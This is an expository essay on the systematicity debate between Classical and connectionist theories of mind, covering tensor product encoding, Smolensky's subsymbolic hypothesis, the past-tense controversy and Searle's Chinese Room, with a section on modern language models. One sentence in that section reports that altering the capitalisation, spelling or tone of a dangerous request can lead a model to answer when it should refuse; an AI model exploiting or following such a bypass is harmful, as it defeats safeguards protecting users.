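In *Connectionism and compositionality*, Chalmers (1993) argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion is too broad. He imagines two behaviourists, Fido and Pavlovian, who tell the first cognitive scientists that conditioning is a fact, so any theory of the mind must either ignore it and be wrong or include it and merely implement behaviourism. They wrongly assume that conditioning is all there is to a mind. Similarly, even if networks combine concepts just as a symbol system does, they might recognise faces,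 judge similarity and control movement in some other way. A symbolic explanation would then be complete only for the abilities that depend on combining concepts.

### Whether the argument proves too much

Chalmers had first attacked the logic of the argument in a conference paper, *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong* (1990). Everyone, including Fodor and Pylyshyn, agrees that a network can implement a Classical machine and that such a network has structured representations. But their case against networks starts with networks that use one node per concept, then claims that nothing changes if a pattern over many units represents each concept. Chalmers pointed out that these two cases cover every network, so the argument, as stated, would show that even networks that implement Classical machines lack structured representations, which is false. He compares it to a proof that life cannot arise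 on any planet, whose inventor, when reminded of Earth, says that she meant any other planet.

A fair answer to this is that Fodor and Pylyshyn are targeting only theories whose representations have no parts. They say repeatedly that the dispute is about representations, not hardware, so their target never included a network that implements a Classical machine. Chalmers considers this reading and replies that it assumes what is in dispute, that only Classical parts can give a representation structure. *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, a 1991 paper, also defends Fodor and Pylyshyn against Chalmers and several other critics, but concludes that their argument fails for a different reason.

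So the argument depends on the claim that nothing else explains systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn support this claim by saying that "there don't seem to be any others on offer". Antony (1991), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn on connectionism*, calls this an invalid use of inference to the best explanation, and concludes that they have set connectionists a real challenge but have not shown that the mind is Classical. A lack of alternatives supports an explanation only until an alternative appears, and several appeared within two years of Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper.

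### Structure without contained parts

Van Gelder (1989), in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, and in a longer article a year later, argued that a structured representation need not contain its parts the way a written sentence contains its words. He illustrated this with a method of turning logical formulas into numbers. Suppose that "not" has the number 3 and the sentence P has the number 5. Then "not P" gets the number 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. The numeral 1944 contains neither a 3 nor a 5, but anyone can recover both numbers by dividing 1944 by 2 as often as possible, which is three times, and then by 3, which is five times.

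Van Gelder calls a scheme for representing compound structures concatenative if the whole contains its parts, and functional if there are only reliable procedures for combining the parts and recovering them. He argues that Classical theories need concatenative schemes because they explain behaviour by the effects of the parts. Connectionists can use functional schemes, so their networks can represent structure without implementing a Classical machine.

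Smolensky's tensor product encoding is a functional scheme that a network can run. It gives each item, or filler, a vector, and gives each role in a sentence another. Here is a small version:

- John is (1, 0) and Mary is (0, 1)
- the agent, who does the loving, is (0.6, 0.8)
- the patient, whom the agent loves, is (−0.8, 0.6)

Multiplying each of John's numbers by the whole agent vector puts John in the role of agent and gives a grid with two rows, (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0). Doing the same for Mary as patient gives the rows (0, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6). Adding the two grids gives "John loves Mary", with the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and four units can hold these four numbers.

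To find out who the agent is, multiply each row by the agent vector, number by number, and add the products. The first row gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, and the second gives −0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The answer is (1, 0), which is John. These are ordinary weighted sums, so a single layer of a network can carry them out. "Mary loves John" uses the same four units and the same vectors:

| Sentence | First row | Second row | Multiplied by agent | Multiplied by patient |
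|---|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (1, 0), John | (0, 1), Mary |
| Mary loves John | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1), Mary | (1, 0), John |

The method returns exact answers because the two role vectors have length one and are at right angles. If they overlapped, retrieving the agent would return John's vector plus a small multiple of Mary's. The same interference arises when a layer stores more features than it has units.

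This small version leaves out the verb. Aydede's *Language of Thought* (1997) describes a fuller version in which "loves" and "Mary" fill roles inside the predicate, and the predicate fills a role in the sentence. Sentences can nest inside other sentences in the same way, although each further level doubles the number of units if the role vectors have two numbers. Within those limits the encoding is systematic, because any filler can go with any role. A network that can represent "John loves Mary" can therefore also represent "Mary loves John".

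### Can absent parts be causes?

In 1990 Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied to Smolensky. According to Aydede, they stipulate that one expression is a Classical constituent of another only if it is present whenever the other is. The expression "John" is not present in the grid for "John loves Mary", even though it can be calculated from the grid. They argue that something absent can't cause anything, so the network's processes cannot be responding to "John".

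They are right about what is present, and different vectors show this more clearly than the small example does. With the vectors above, the first row of the grid belongs to John and the second to Mary, which still looks a little like storing them separately. But suppose John is (0.8, 0.6) and Mary is (−0.6, 0.8). The rows for "John loves Mary" are then (0.96, 0.28) and (−0.28, 0.96). Each of the four numbers is the sum of a contribution from John and one from Mary, so no unit or group of units holds John alone. Multiplying the grid by the agent vector still gives exactly (0.8, 0.6), the vector for John.

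The conclusion about causes doesn't follow, however, because a process can respond to the structure without first recovering the parts. Take a layer of a network that replaces each row (*x*, *y*) with

(−0.96*x* − 0.28*y*, −0.28*x* + 0.96*y*).

This turns (0.6, 0.8) into (−0.8, 0.6) and vice versa, so it changes "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John". It also works with the overlapping vectors for John and Mary, and with any other vectors, because it swaps the two roles regardless of who fills them. One fixed set of weights therefore applies the rule "swap the agent and the patient" to every sentence of this form, although the network never holds John or Mary separately. The four activations are the causes, but they have their values because John is the agent. If someone else were the agent, the result would differ as the rule predicts. Symbols in a conventional computer also act only through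 voltages, but each symbol has its own voltages.

Chalmers showed that a network can learn an operation of this kind. He combined five subjects, five verbs and five objects into 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and paired each with its passive, such as "Michael is loved by John". An encoder designed by the computer scientist Jordan Pollack learned to compress the parts of each sentence into a vector of 13 units and to unpack them again. A second network learned from 75 pairs to turn the vector of an active sentence directly into the vector of its passive. For all 50 remaining active sentences, the resulting vector unpacked into the correct passive. A network trained in the reverse direction did equally well.

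The second network's perfect scores on new sentences show that it had not simply memorised its pairs. But the test was easy, because the encoder had already learned all 250 sentences, including those in the test, and the second network had seen 60 per cent of the possible pairs. Chalmers says that people need far less exposure. The experiment does prove that a network can work on structure directly, which is all he claims for it.

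Aydede argues that whether a representation contains its parts is a detail of how a machine realises it, and that the arguments for a language of thought never depended on this detail. They require only that representations have a systematic structure and that processes respond to it. If Smolensky's networks meet these conditions, they are language-of-thought systems of a new and interesting kind, a conclusion that neither side wanted. Van Gelder reads Fodor and Pylyshyn more accurately, since they say that Classical expressions "literally contain, as proper parts" the expressions they consist of. But Aydede's view is more helpful for deciding what explains a network's behaviour. The rule "swap the agent and the patient" predicts what the layer does in every case and is also the reason those weights work, so it is a good explanation whether or not the network counts as Classical. Smolensky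 himself thought that such rules would hold only approximately in realistic networks.

### Possible or necessary

In another objection, which Chalmers quotes, Fodor and McLaughlin argued that the problem was to explain why minds have to be systematic, not just to show that a network could be. Smolensky can wire a network to represent "*a* loves *b*" only if it also represents "*b* loves *a*", but he could just as easily wire one to represent "*a* loves *b*" only if it also represents the last of the Mohicans.

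Chalmers answers that badly wired networks are irrelevant, because a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, yet human thought is still systematic as a matter of law. The relevant question is whether the same system would still have become systematic if it had developed in a different environment. A full connectionist explanation would therefore identify the property that makes some networks systematic and show that normal development reliably produces it. In 1993 connectionists had candidates for this property but had not explained how development produces it.

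A symbol system can also be unsystematic. For example, a programmer can write a Classical grammar in which only John may be the subject of "loves". Fodor and Pylyshyn say that a Classical theorist would have to make a special effort to produce such gaps, whereas we should expect them in a network. That is a reasonable point about what each architecture does by default, but it doesn't show that either one makes systematicity a law. The 1994 paper *On being systematically connectionist* lists models by Pollack, Smolensky, Chalmers and others as attempts to meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, and notes that it was generally unclear whether they had succeeded.

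### What later networks changed

Critics of the premise had always replied that networks are more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed, and that people are less so. Griffiths and colleagues update both replies. For a long time, the evidence gave little support to the first reply. Newer designs did not solve the problem by themselves, and networks trained on perfectly systematic data still failed to generalise systematically. Fodor and McLaughlin were right that nothing in the architecture guarantees systematic generalisation.

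Networks did better with a different kind of training in an experiment that Marco Baroni and Brenden Lake, who is also one of Griffiths's co-authors, published in 2023. They used meta-learning, in which a network practises learning. In ordinary training, researchers give a network one task and hope that it will cope with new cases. In meta-learning, they give it a long series of small tasks, each with a few examples to study and some new cases to answer. These tasks reward the network for generalising from the examples in the right way, so it gets better at doing this with tasks it has never seen.

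Lake and Baroni's experiment used invented languages. If "dax" means a red dot, "wif" a green dot, and "dax blick" three red dots, a person will guess that "wif blick" means three green dots. A small network with no built-in symbols, trained on many such languages, could make the same kind of guess about a new one from examples, without any change to its weights. Griffiths and colleagues add that people also rely on rough guesses that depart from a language's rules. Networks trained in this way matched the variety of people's answers better than purely symbolic models did.

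Large language models then showed similar abilities much more broadly. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that learning to predict text is a form of meta-learning, since a long text often contains examples from which a model can work out what comes next. Language models can write a proof in Shakespearean verse that there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to appear in their training data. Even for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, about 67 per cent of generated sentences had a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data shared. Language models also don't show the gaps that Fodor and Pylyshyn expected, and nobody reports a current model that can discuss John's love for Mary but not Mary's for John.

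Griffiths and colleagues listed different kinds of failure in 2025. Changing the capitalisation, spelling or tone of a dangerous request could lead a model to answer when it should have refused. Image generators sometimes gave a property to the wrong object, or made mistakes when a prompt combined many attributes. People share some of these weaknesses. Like language models, they are worse at judging whether an argument is valid when its conclusion conflicts with what they know about the world. People also get lost in deeply nested sentences, and some network failures on long inputs may likewise come from limited memory rather than a lack of the relevant ability.

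Griffiths and colleagues conclude from this that systematic behaviour is no longer good evidence for symbols in the mechanism. They attribute this behaviour largely to the training data, which come from symbolic systems such as language, mathematics and computer code. They therefore use symbols to describe the problem a network solves, not the steps it takes.

This is a strong reply to the claim that networks without built-in symbols cannot be systematic, but a weaker reply to the dilemma as a whole. Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed only that a systematic network would turn out to have structured representations, not that such a network was impossible. A language model that handles "Mary loves John" correctly may have learned to build such representations during training, in which case it implements a symbol system. Griffiths and colleagues leave this possibility open, and no amount of correct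 behaviour can exclude it. Given current networks, we can no longer infer the mechanism from behaviour alone.

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, who in 2023 called the language-of-thought hypothesis "the best game in town", extend it to vision, so their case doesn't rest on language alone. Defenders of the hypothesis can also point out that people wrote the systematic text used to train language models. If people write systematically because they think in structured symbols, then the models reproduce that pattern without explaining it.

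The amount of data also matters. Language models learn from trillions of words, while a person hears or reads roughly 10 million to 100 million, and models trained on only that much are noticeably less capable. A child becomes systematic with far fewer words, possibly because the child starts with structured symbols. Griffiths and colleagues accept that current models are not realistic models of development, but they point out that meta-learning can give a network some of the same head start. Both replies concern how people came to think systematically, so neither is a reason to expect structured symbols inside a network trained on trillions of words.

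## Smolensky's view that symbolic rules are approximations

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a neural network either implements a symbol system or cannot explain structured thought. Smolensky argued in 1988 for a third kind of network, which symbolic rules describe well for principled reasons, but not exactly. A symbol-level explanation of such a network can be useful but wrong in detail.

### The subsymbolic hypothesis

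A beginner in physics solves a problem by following textbook rules one at a time, while an expert often just sees the answer. Smolensky attributes the first kind of thinking to a "conscious rule interpreter" and the second to an "intuitive processor", which is also responsible for perception, practised movement and fluent speech. Cognitive scientists had traditionally assumed that the intuitive processor follows rules too, only unconsciously, and that these rules use much the same concepts as conscious thought. Smolensky's alternative, which he numbers hypothesis 8, has three parts:

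- 8a: The state of the intuitive processor is a list of numbers, one for each unit. An equation determines how these numbers change, and the weights in the equation are the processor's knowledge.
- 8b: Concepts have distributed representations, and individual units do not stand for concepts.
- 8c: Complete, formal and precise descriptions of the intuitive processor are generally tractable only at the subconceptual level, the level of individual units, and not at the conceptual level.

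The first part makes the second necessary. In a symbol system, each symbol has a simple meaning, but the program can do complicated things with it. A unit in a network can perform only a simple calculation. If each unit also stood for one everyday concept, the network could do little more than pass activation between associated concepts, which is not enough to answer questions or judge grammar. Since the operations are simple, the relation between units and concepts has to be complicated.

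The third part of Smolensky's view allows conceptual-level descriptions that are incomplete, informal or imprecise. An incomplete description covers only some aspects of the processing, an informal one describes complex behaviour in qualitative terms, and an imprecise one holds only approximately or under ideal conditions. In *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues built a network from people's descriptions of imagined rooms. It has one unit for each of 40 features, such as having a window, and its connections reflect how the features occur together. When the units for a ceiling and an oven are turned on, the network turns on the unit for a coffee pot but not the one for a computer. The network has no unit for kitchens, but a natural informal explanation is that it has the concept of a kitchen. Smolensky thinks such explanations are useful,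 though one might even call them metaphorical.

By "tractable", Smolensky meant simple enough for building models, making predictions and giving explanations. He claimed that no complete conceptual-level description is tractable in this sense, and he told his critics that existence in principle was not the issue. Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, reads the hypothesis as denying that such a description exists. Smolensky encourages this reading when he writes in his own summary that the intuitive processor "does not admit" one. The claim about tractability is weaker and easier to defend, but it partly depends on the tools available, because a description that is too long for a person to use might be manageable for a computer.

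### Why simulation doesn't settle the question

On the implementation view, a symbolic program gives an exact and complete conceptual-level account of any network that is a good model of thought. Under Hypothesis 8c, no such account is available, so the two views can't both be true. Smolensky wrote that his research programme would suffer a "genuine defeat" if the implementation view turned out to be right.

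A conventional computer can simulate any network, and a network can carry out any symbolic program, but Smolensky holds that the views still conflict because of what the symbols stand for. The symbols in a simulation of a network, such as a language model running on a digital computer, don't stand for everyday concepts. When a network carries out a symbolic program about, say, electric circuits, it has an exact description in everyday concepts, so it is not the kind of network that hypothesis 8 describes. Chalmers likewise holds that the two approaches differ in how they use representations, not in the type of machine.

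In his replies to critics, Smolensky distinguishes implementation from a looser relation he calls refinement. If a computer implements a spreadsheet program, the program is guaranteed to describe exactly what happens to the cells. A lower-level theory that refines a higher-level one implies only that the higher-level laws hold approximately and in certain circumstances.

Smolensky modeled the refinement of symbolic theories on the relation between quantum and classical mechanics. Classical mechanics describes planets and billiard balls extremely well. Yet if quantum mechanics is right, classical mechanics is literally false, because it assumes that every object always has an exact position and speed. Physicists can show that the classical laws become accurate when objects are heavy and slow, so they know when to trust the laws and why. Smolensky wanted cognitive scientists to work out when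 and in what respects symbolic theories hold, and why.

Smolensky suggested several conditions under which symbolic theories should become more accurate. With more units or stronger connections, a network's soft tendencies become something like rules. With more time, a network is more likely to reach the best available answer. Stored patterns interfere with each other less when they overlap less, as with the role vectors in a tensor product. These suggestions were mostly a plan for research, and Smolensky said it was far from clear whether networks could match the power of symbolic computation.

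In a commentary published with the article, the philosopher Stephen Stich drew a different lesson from physics. He compared symbols to caloric, a fluid that scientists once identified with heat and that turned out not to exist. Smolensky replied that the laws of thermodynamics survived after scientists abandoned caloric, and that the theory of moving molecules explained why those laws hold. This is a good defence of symbolic laws, but a weaker defence of the claim that symbols exist inside the network. Smolensky accepted that symbols would turn out to be more abstract than symbolic theories had assumed.

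### Following a rule on purpose

Smolensky makes an exception for people who consciously follow a rule, such as a student working through a method step by step. He expects a symbolic program to describe this kind of thinking closely, even if the whole brain is a neural network.

Smolensky explains how a network that can process language could follow a rule. The network stores the sentence "if the light is red, stop" as a pattern of activity. When the light is red, part of this pattern is already active, and the network's memory fills in the rest. The network then interprets the word "stop" and carries out the instruction. It can interpret only one verbal instruction at a time, so it follows rules one after another. With practice, its weights come to produce the right action directly from the input, before the slower process of retrieving the rule has begun.

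On this account, a rule can explain nearly exactly what a beginner does but only approximately what the same person does a year later, even if the behaviour looks the same. Smolensky admitted that nobody could yet build a network with enough command of language to work this way. Language models now routinely follow written instructions, but this doesn't show that they use the mechanism he described.

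### A circuit model without if-then rules

Smolensky's most detailed example is a small network that he had built with Mary Riley. Riley and Smolensky (1984), in *A Parallel Model of Sequential Problem Solving*, consider a battery connected to two resistors, R₁ and R₂, one after the other. Someone increases R₂ and leaves R₁ and the battery's voltage unchanged. The problem is to work out whether the other quantities in the circuit go up, go down or stay the same. A production system, which is a program made of if-then rules, can solve it in four steps:

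| Step | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R₂ goes up and R₁ stays the same | the total resistance goes up |
| 2 | the total voltage stays the same and the total resistance goes up | the current goes down |
| 3 | R₁ stays the same and the current goes down | the voltage across R₁ goes down |
| 4 | the voltage across R₁ goes down and the total voltage stays the same | the voltage across R₂ goes up |

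The network has none of these rules. It has 14 feature units, two for each of the seven quantities in the circuit. One unit in each pair is +1 if the quantity has changed and −1 if it hasn't, and the other is +1 for up and −1 for down. Another 65 units, called knowledge atoms, can each be on or off. Each atom represents one way the laws of physics allow three quantities to change or stay the same together, such as "the current goes down, the voltage across R₁ goes down, R₁ stays the same".

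The atoms come from five laws. The first is that the two resistances add up to the total resistance, and the second is that the two voltages add up to the total voltage. The other three apply Ohm's law, that voltage equals current times resistance, to R₁, to R₂ and to the whole circuit. Each law relates three quantities that can each go up, go down or stay the same, which gives 27 combinations, of which the law allows 13. For example, if both resistances go up, the total must go up, but if one goes up and the other goes down, the total can change in either direction or stay the same.

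The network looks for a state in which its features and active atoms agree with one another as much as possible. The measure of agreement is called harmony. Each active atom contributes

(agreements − disagreements) ÷ connections − κ,

and the harmony of the whole state is the sum of these contributions. The number κ sets how strict the matching is. The atom in the example above has five connections, two for the current, two for the voltage and one for R₁, because the direction of a change doesn't matter if there was no change. If all five features agree with the atom, the fraction is 1. If the voltage across R₁ is currently up instead of down, there are four agreements and one disagreement, so the fraction is 3/5. When κ is 0.3, this imperfect match still adds 0.3 to the harmony. When κ is 0.9, it subtracts 0.3, and only a perfect match makes a positive contribution.

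At the start, the network has the three known changes as fixed values. The other features have random values, and all the atoms are off. The units then update repeatedly, each choosing between its two values at random but favouring the one that gives more harmony. A number called the temperature, *T*, controls how strong this preference is. If turning on an atom would add 0.3 to the harmony, the probability that it turns on is

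1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−0.3/*T*)),

which is 57 per cent when *T* is 1 and 95 per cent when *T* is 0.1. Riley and Smolensky gradually lowered the temperature and raised κ. Early on, many atoms are active and the features fluctuate. By the end, the active atoms have dwindled towards the five that match the answer perfectly, one for each law.

Each trial involved 40,000 updates, or about 500 for each unit, and the network gave the correct answer in 28 of 30 trials. No single update resembles a step of reasoning, but when Riley and Smolensky averaged the trials, the unknown quantities settled in the same order as in the production system: total resistance, current, voltage across R₁ and voltage across R₂.

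The structure of the problem explains this order. At first, only the law of adding resistances has two of its three quantities fixed, so it determines the total resistance. Once the total has settled, Ohm's law for the whole circuit also has two fixed quantities, which determine the current. The current then determines the voltage across R₁, which determines the voltage across R₂. Taken together, many small random decisions look like four rules firing in turn. But the resemblance is only rough, because the first two quantities settled almost together, and an average can hide differences between trials.

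### Where Ohm's law stops describing the network

If a problem has exactly one correct answer and the network has unlimited time, it always finds that answer. Smolensky points out that in these ideal conditions the laws of physics describe the network's answers exactly, as though they were written down inside it. Outside these conditions, the network behaves differently from a system that applies the laws as strict rules:

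- If a problem gives too little information, several answers may have equally high harmony. For example, if R₂ goes up and R₁ goes down, the total resistance could go up, go down or stay the same. The network settles on one of the possible answers, and it may choose a different one next time.
- If a problem contradicts itself, for example by stating that both resistors go up and the total resistance goes down, no answer can satisfy all the laws. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction. The network settles on an answer that satisfies as many of the constraints as possible.
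- If the network has too little time, it is more likely to stop at a wrong answer, but its performance declines gradually.

In Smolensky's summary, the network "can violate Ohm's Law if it has to". For this one circuit, he and Riley could say when the symbolic description is exact, when it fails and why, which is what he asked of cognitive science in general.

The example only partly supports his broader hypothesis. Riley and Smolensky derived the atoms from the laws of physics, so it is not surprising that those laws describe the network well. The features are also everyday concepts of circuit theory, such as "the current has changed", whereas hypothesis 8b is about units that don't stand for such concepts. The model therefore shows how strict rules can emerge from soft constraints, but not how concepts can emerge from units without conceptual meanings.

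Ohm's law also covers more cases than the network can handle. The law applies to any resistor, while the network has separate atoms for each of the three places where it applies the law, and it can't analyse a circuit with a third resistor. Riley and Smolensky considered this lack of general symbol manipulation a grave disadvantage. In his commentary, the philosopher Georges Rey made a related objection, that people who have seen a form of inference can apply it to any number of new cases. Someone who explained the circuit network by saying that it knows Ohm's law would correctly predict its answers about this circuit but wrongly expect it to handle others.

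### Concepts that change with their context

Symbolic theories assume that a symbol is the same wherever it appears. Smolensky expected the corresponding patterns in a network to vary, and he illustrated this with an idea Pylyshyn had put forward in a debate, which was to find a network's representation of coffee by subtracting its pattern for a cup without coffee from its pattern for a cup with coffee. The remaining features might include a hot liquid, a burnt smell, a brown liquid with a flat top and curved sides, and a brown liquid touching porcelain. These features represent coffee as it appears in a cup. Starting with a can of coffee or a coffee tree would leave different features, presumably with grounds or beans in place of the hot liquid.

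Smolensky therefore holds that a network represents coffee with a family of similar patterns rather than a single one. The context of a symbol in a symbolic expression consists of the other symbols around it, but in a network the context also changes the pattern that serves as the symbol. Some features, such as brown liquid touching porcelain, belong to the combination of coffee and cup rather than to either alone. But the patterns share enough features to have similar effects. If another part of the network responds mainly to these shared features, a rule such as "coffee keeps people awake" will hold for coffee in nearly any container.

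This could make long chains of reasoning unreliable. Fodor and Pylyshyn's inference about turtles and Ferraris works only if "slower than" keeps its meaning. If the pattern for "slower than" changed slightly with each new pair of animals or cars, the conclusion would probably still hold after one or two steps, but the errors could add up. Smolensky's example doesn't show how large such changes are. He made up its features to explain the idea, and admitted that a proper example would use features below the level of everyday concepts.

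In their commentary, Antony and the philosopher Joseph Levine asked what it could mean for a symbolic theory to be approximately true of a network. If the structure of the network's representations plays no part in causing its behaviour, they argued, the theory gets only the inputs and outputs right, and its explanation of them is "fantasy". If the structure does play a part, the network implements the theory. They doubted that there was a third possibility. Smolensky replied that the similar patterns for coffee have nearly the same effects as identical symbols would, so structure can matter to an explanation even if the explanation isn't exact.

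The circuit model supports Smolensky on this point. The total resistance settles early and then helps determine the current, as the production system's rules describe, so the rules are accurate about more than the inputs and outputs. But the network doesn't implement the production system, because nothing in it corresponds to a rule firing all at once, and its settling can go wrong in ways that the rules don't allow.

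### The debate over the past tense

Other connectionists suggested that rules have a smaller role. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that "talk at the level of units and activations" is preferable for describing human thought. The best-known example is Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 past-tense network, which does not contain the rule "add -ed". It represents fine details of sound in their context, such as a rounded sound between a front sound and a back sound, rather than whole words.

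The network was meant to explain why children who already say "went" later start to say "goed". Smolensky argues that this is puzzling only if we assume the child has stored "went" as a separate fact. In the network, the same connections handle every verb. When the vocabulary is small and mostly irregular, they produce "went" reliably. After many regular verbs are added, strong connections push towards "-ed", and the network needs more training before it can cancel them for "go".

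The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince wrote the most influential criticism of the model. Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism*, examined it at length, and they summarised several problems in their commentary on Smolensky's article:

- The network sometimes blended competing answers, giving "membled" as the past tense of "mail" and "toureder" as the past tense of "tour".
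- It could not give different past tenses to "ring" and "wring", because they sound the same and it had no other information about them.
- English speakers say that a hockey player "high-sticked" an opponent, even though the past tense of "stick" is "stuck". The verb comes from a noun, so its similarity to irregular verbs doesn't matter, but the network relied on similarity of sound.
- The explanation of "goed" requires a shift from mostly irregular to mostly regular verbs in what children hear, and Prince and Pinker say that no such shift takes place.

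The last objection is the most damaging to the model as an account of how children learn, because it contradicts the assumption that makes the network's errors resemble children's. Prince and Pinker propose that children first memorise past tenses and later form a rule. The problem with "ring" and "wring" is easier to fix. Smolensky replied that a network can have extra features that identify each word, so words that sound the same have different patterns.

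"High-sticked" is a test of Smolensky's view. If "add -ed" were only a summary of similarities between verbs, it should fail for a verb that sounds just like an irregular one. Speakers apply it anyway, which suggests that the rule describes people better than the network does, at least in this case. A network that also had information about where a verb came from might do the same, but Rumelhart and McClelland's network lacked that information.

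Pinker and Prince said they had never claimed that such networks could not learn the past-tense rule in principle. They were asking which theory is true of people. They also warned against defending connectionism by making networks ever more flexible. Prince and Pinker (1988) argued that a researcher can either make testable predictions from simple networks, which will explain some things and not others, or move to networks that can compute anything. In the second case, they said, the explanation comes from the rules that the networks happen to implement. Smolensky's circuit model shows that these are not the only options, because it makes specific predictions about when rules will fail. But the past-tense network had no comparable theory of when "add -ed" should hold.

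The dispute continued for decades, and McClelland and Patterson defended the connectionist side. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) judged the original work enormously successful in stimulating research on the past tense and on networks more generally.

### Whether distributed networks can be explained at all

Some critics of neural networks draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from distributed representations. In a post for Communications of the ACM, the AI researcher Walid Saba argues that nobody will ever be able to explain the decisions of deep neural networks, which are networks with many layers. His argument has three premises:

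1. There can be no explanation without semantics, meaning that the parts of the explanation must stand for something.
2. There can be no semantics unless composition is invertible, meaning that one can recover the parts from the whole.
3. Composition in deep networks is not invertible.

Saba supports the third premise with the example of a unit that has two inputs and an activation of 0.87. Infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights would produce this activation, so we can't determine from it alone which combination did. He concludes that no unit or group of units can have a meaning that would explain the output.

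The example is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Someone studying a trained network doesn't have to guess the weights and inputs from the number 0.87, because the weights are fixed and the computer can record every activation. Suppose the weights are 0.5 and 0.3 and the inputs are 1.2 and 0.9. The first input contributes 0.6 and the second contributes 0.27, which adds up to 0.87. The same method works for every unit in the network, back to the original input.

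Ordinary symbolic calculations aren't invertible in Saba's sense either. In a later post, *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, he describes a symbolic machine that can explain why 3 × (5 + 2) is 21. Nobody could recover that expression from the answer alone, because 20 + 1 is also 21. The machine can explain the answer because it still has the expression and the steps. A network's weights and recorded activations also provide the steps, though in a much less readable form.

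Some network representations let one recover the parts from the whole. Tensor products, for example, let one recover the lover and the beloved from a representation of one person loving another. Saba also concedes in his first post that a group of hidden units usually represents some recognisable feature, such as a cat's whiskers. This undermines his claim that no group of units can have a meaning, and is close to Smolensky's view that concepts correspond to patterns over many units.

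A complete record of a network's activations explains its output in terms of numbers, but it may be hard to find the patterns that correspond to concepts, or to show that the network uses them. Saba is right that a single unit's activation usually won't provide a conceptual explanation. Researchers have to study particular networks to find out whether patterns of units can provide one, and how accurate it would be.

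## Searle's objections to explanation by symbols

Smolensky objected that symbolic explanations are only approximately true. The philosopher John Searle's objections would apply even if they were exactly true. In 1980 he argued that a machine can't understand anything merely by following rules for manipulating symbols. In 1990 he added that nothing is a symbol unless somebody treats it as one, so symbols can't explain how a brain works. The 1980 argument does little to undermine symbol-level explanations of a network's behaviour, but the 1990 argument would rule them out if it were correct.

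### The Chinese Room

Searle imagines himself shut in a room with baskets of Chinese characters, which he can't read, and a rule book in English. The book identifies the characters only by their shapes and tells him which ones to put together. People outside hand in strings of characters, and he follows the book and hands other strings back. He doesn't know that the strings he receives are questions and the strings he returns are answers. Someone might ask for his favourite colour, and he would reply that it is blue but that he also likes green. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. The rule book is a program, and a computer running it does nothing that he doesn't do, so Searle concludes that the computer wouldn't understand Chinese either.

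In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) gives a later version of the argument that uses three axioms. "Syntax" here means the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them, and "semantics" means what thoughts or symbols are about.

1. Computer programs are syntactic.
2. Human minds have semantic contents.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.

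Searle concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for having a mind. He is arguing against "strong AI", the view that having a mind consists in running the right program. He accepts that machines can think, since he counts brains as machines, and he leaves open whether silicon could do what neurons do. But he sees no more reason to expect a simulation of thinking to think than to expect a simulation of digestion to digest pizza.

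The most common answer, called the systems reply, is that Searle doesn't understand Chinese but the whole room does, just as a brain understands things that no single neuron understands. Searle responds by imagining that he memorises the rule book and follows it in his head. The whole system is then inside him, he argues, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. According to Chalmers, many critics think this confuses two systems that are in the same place. A computer can run a chess program and a spreadsheet at once, and the spreadsheet can add even if the chess program can't.

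The robot reply holds that a computer's symbols would have meaning if cameras and mechanical arms connected them to the world in the right way. Searle answered in 1980 that the man in the room would just receive more symbols, some from a camera, without knowing where they came from. Chalmers points out that Searle also has in mind a kind of content that a brain kept alive in a vat would still have. Connections to the outside world can't supply this content, because it doesn't depend on them.

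### The Chinese gym

Searle thought his Chinese room argument applied equally to neural networks. He replaced the room with a gym full of men who speak only English and carry out the operations of a network's units and connections. The gym gives correct answers in Chinese, but nobody in it understands the language. One man working through the same operations in sequence could also compute whatever the gym computes, so Searle saw nothing in the parallel design that could produce understanding.

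The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland replied in the same issue of the magazine, in *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), that no neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English, so the ignorance of each man in the gym proves nothing. They also calculate that a gym on the scale of a brain, with one person for each neuron and a child running along each connection, would need at least 10¹⁴ people, more than the populations of 10,000 Earths. They don't insist that such a system would think, but it would be a large, slow, working model of a brain, and they don't trust anyone's intuition about it.

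The Churchlands' main objection is that Searle's third axiom already contains most of his conclusion. To show this, they invent a similar argument against the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who proposed in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A man in a dark room waves a magnet up and down. This makes electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so a critic concludes that such waves aren't sufficient for light. In fact the room looks dark because the man is waving the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵. The Churchlands agree with Searle that the room in his own example doesn't understand Chinese, but they deny that he can know from this example that no manipulation of symbols could produce understanding.

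Searle replies that the comparison with light fails because light has physical causes and effects, whereas the only power symbols have as such is to cause the next step in the program. This may be a good reason to doubt that symbols produce consciousness. But by granting symbols this power, Searle concedes a great deal about explanation, because a symbol-level explanation of behaviour needs no other power.

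### Explaining the room's answers

Searle's thought experiment assumes a rule book that reproduces the behaviour of a Chinese speaker. If someone asks why the room gave "blue" as its favourite colour, the relevant rules fully explain the answer. Searle denies only that following the rules amounts to understanding. A person can therefore accept all three of Searle's axioms and still believe that symbols and rules fully explain what a network does.

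However, the story doesn't show that any real network has such an explanation. A rule book for a language model could consist entirely of arithmetic, with no rule about colours or preferences.

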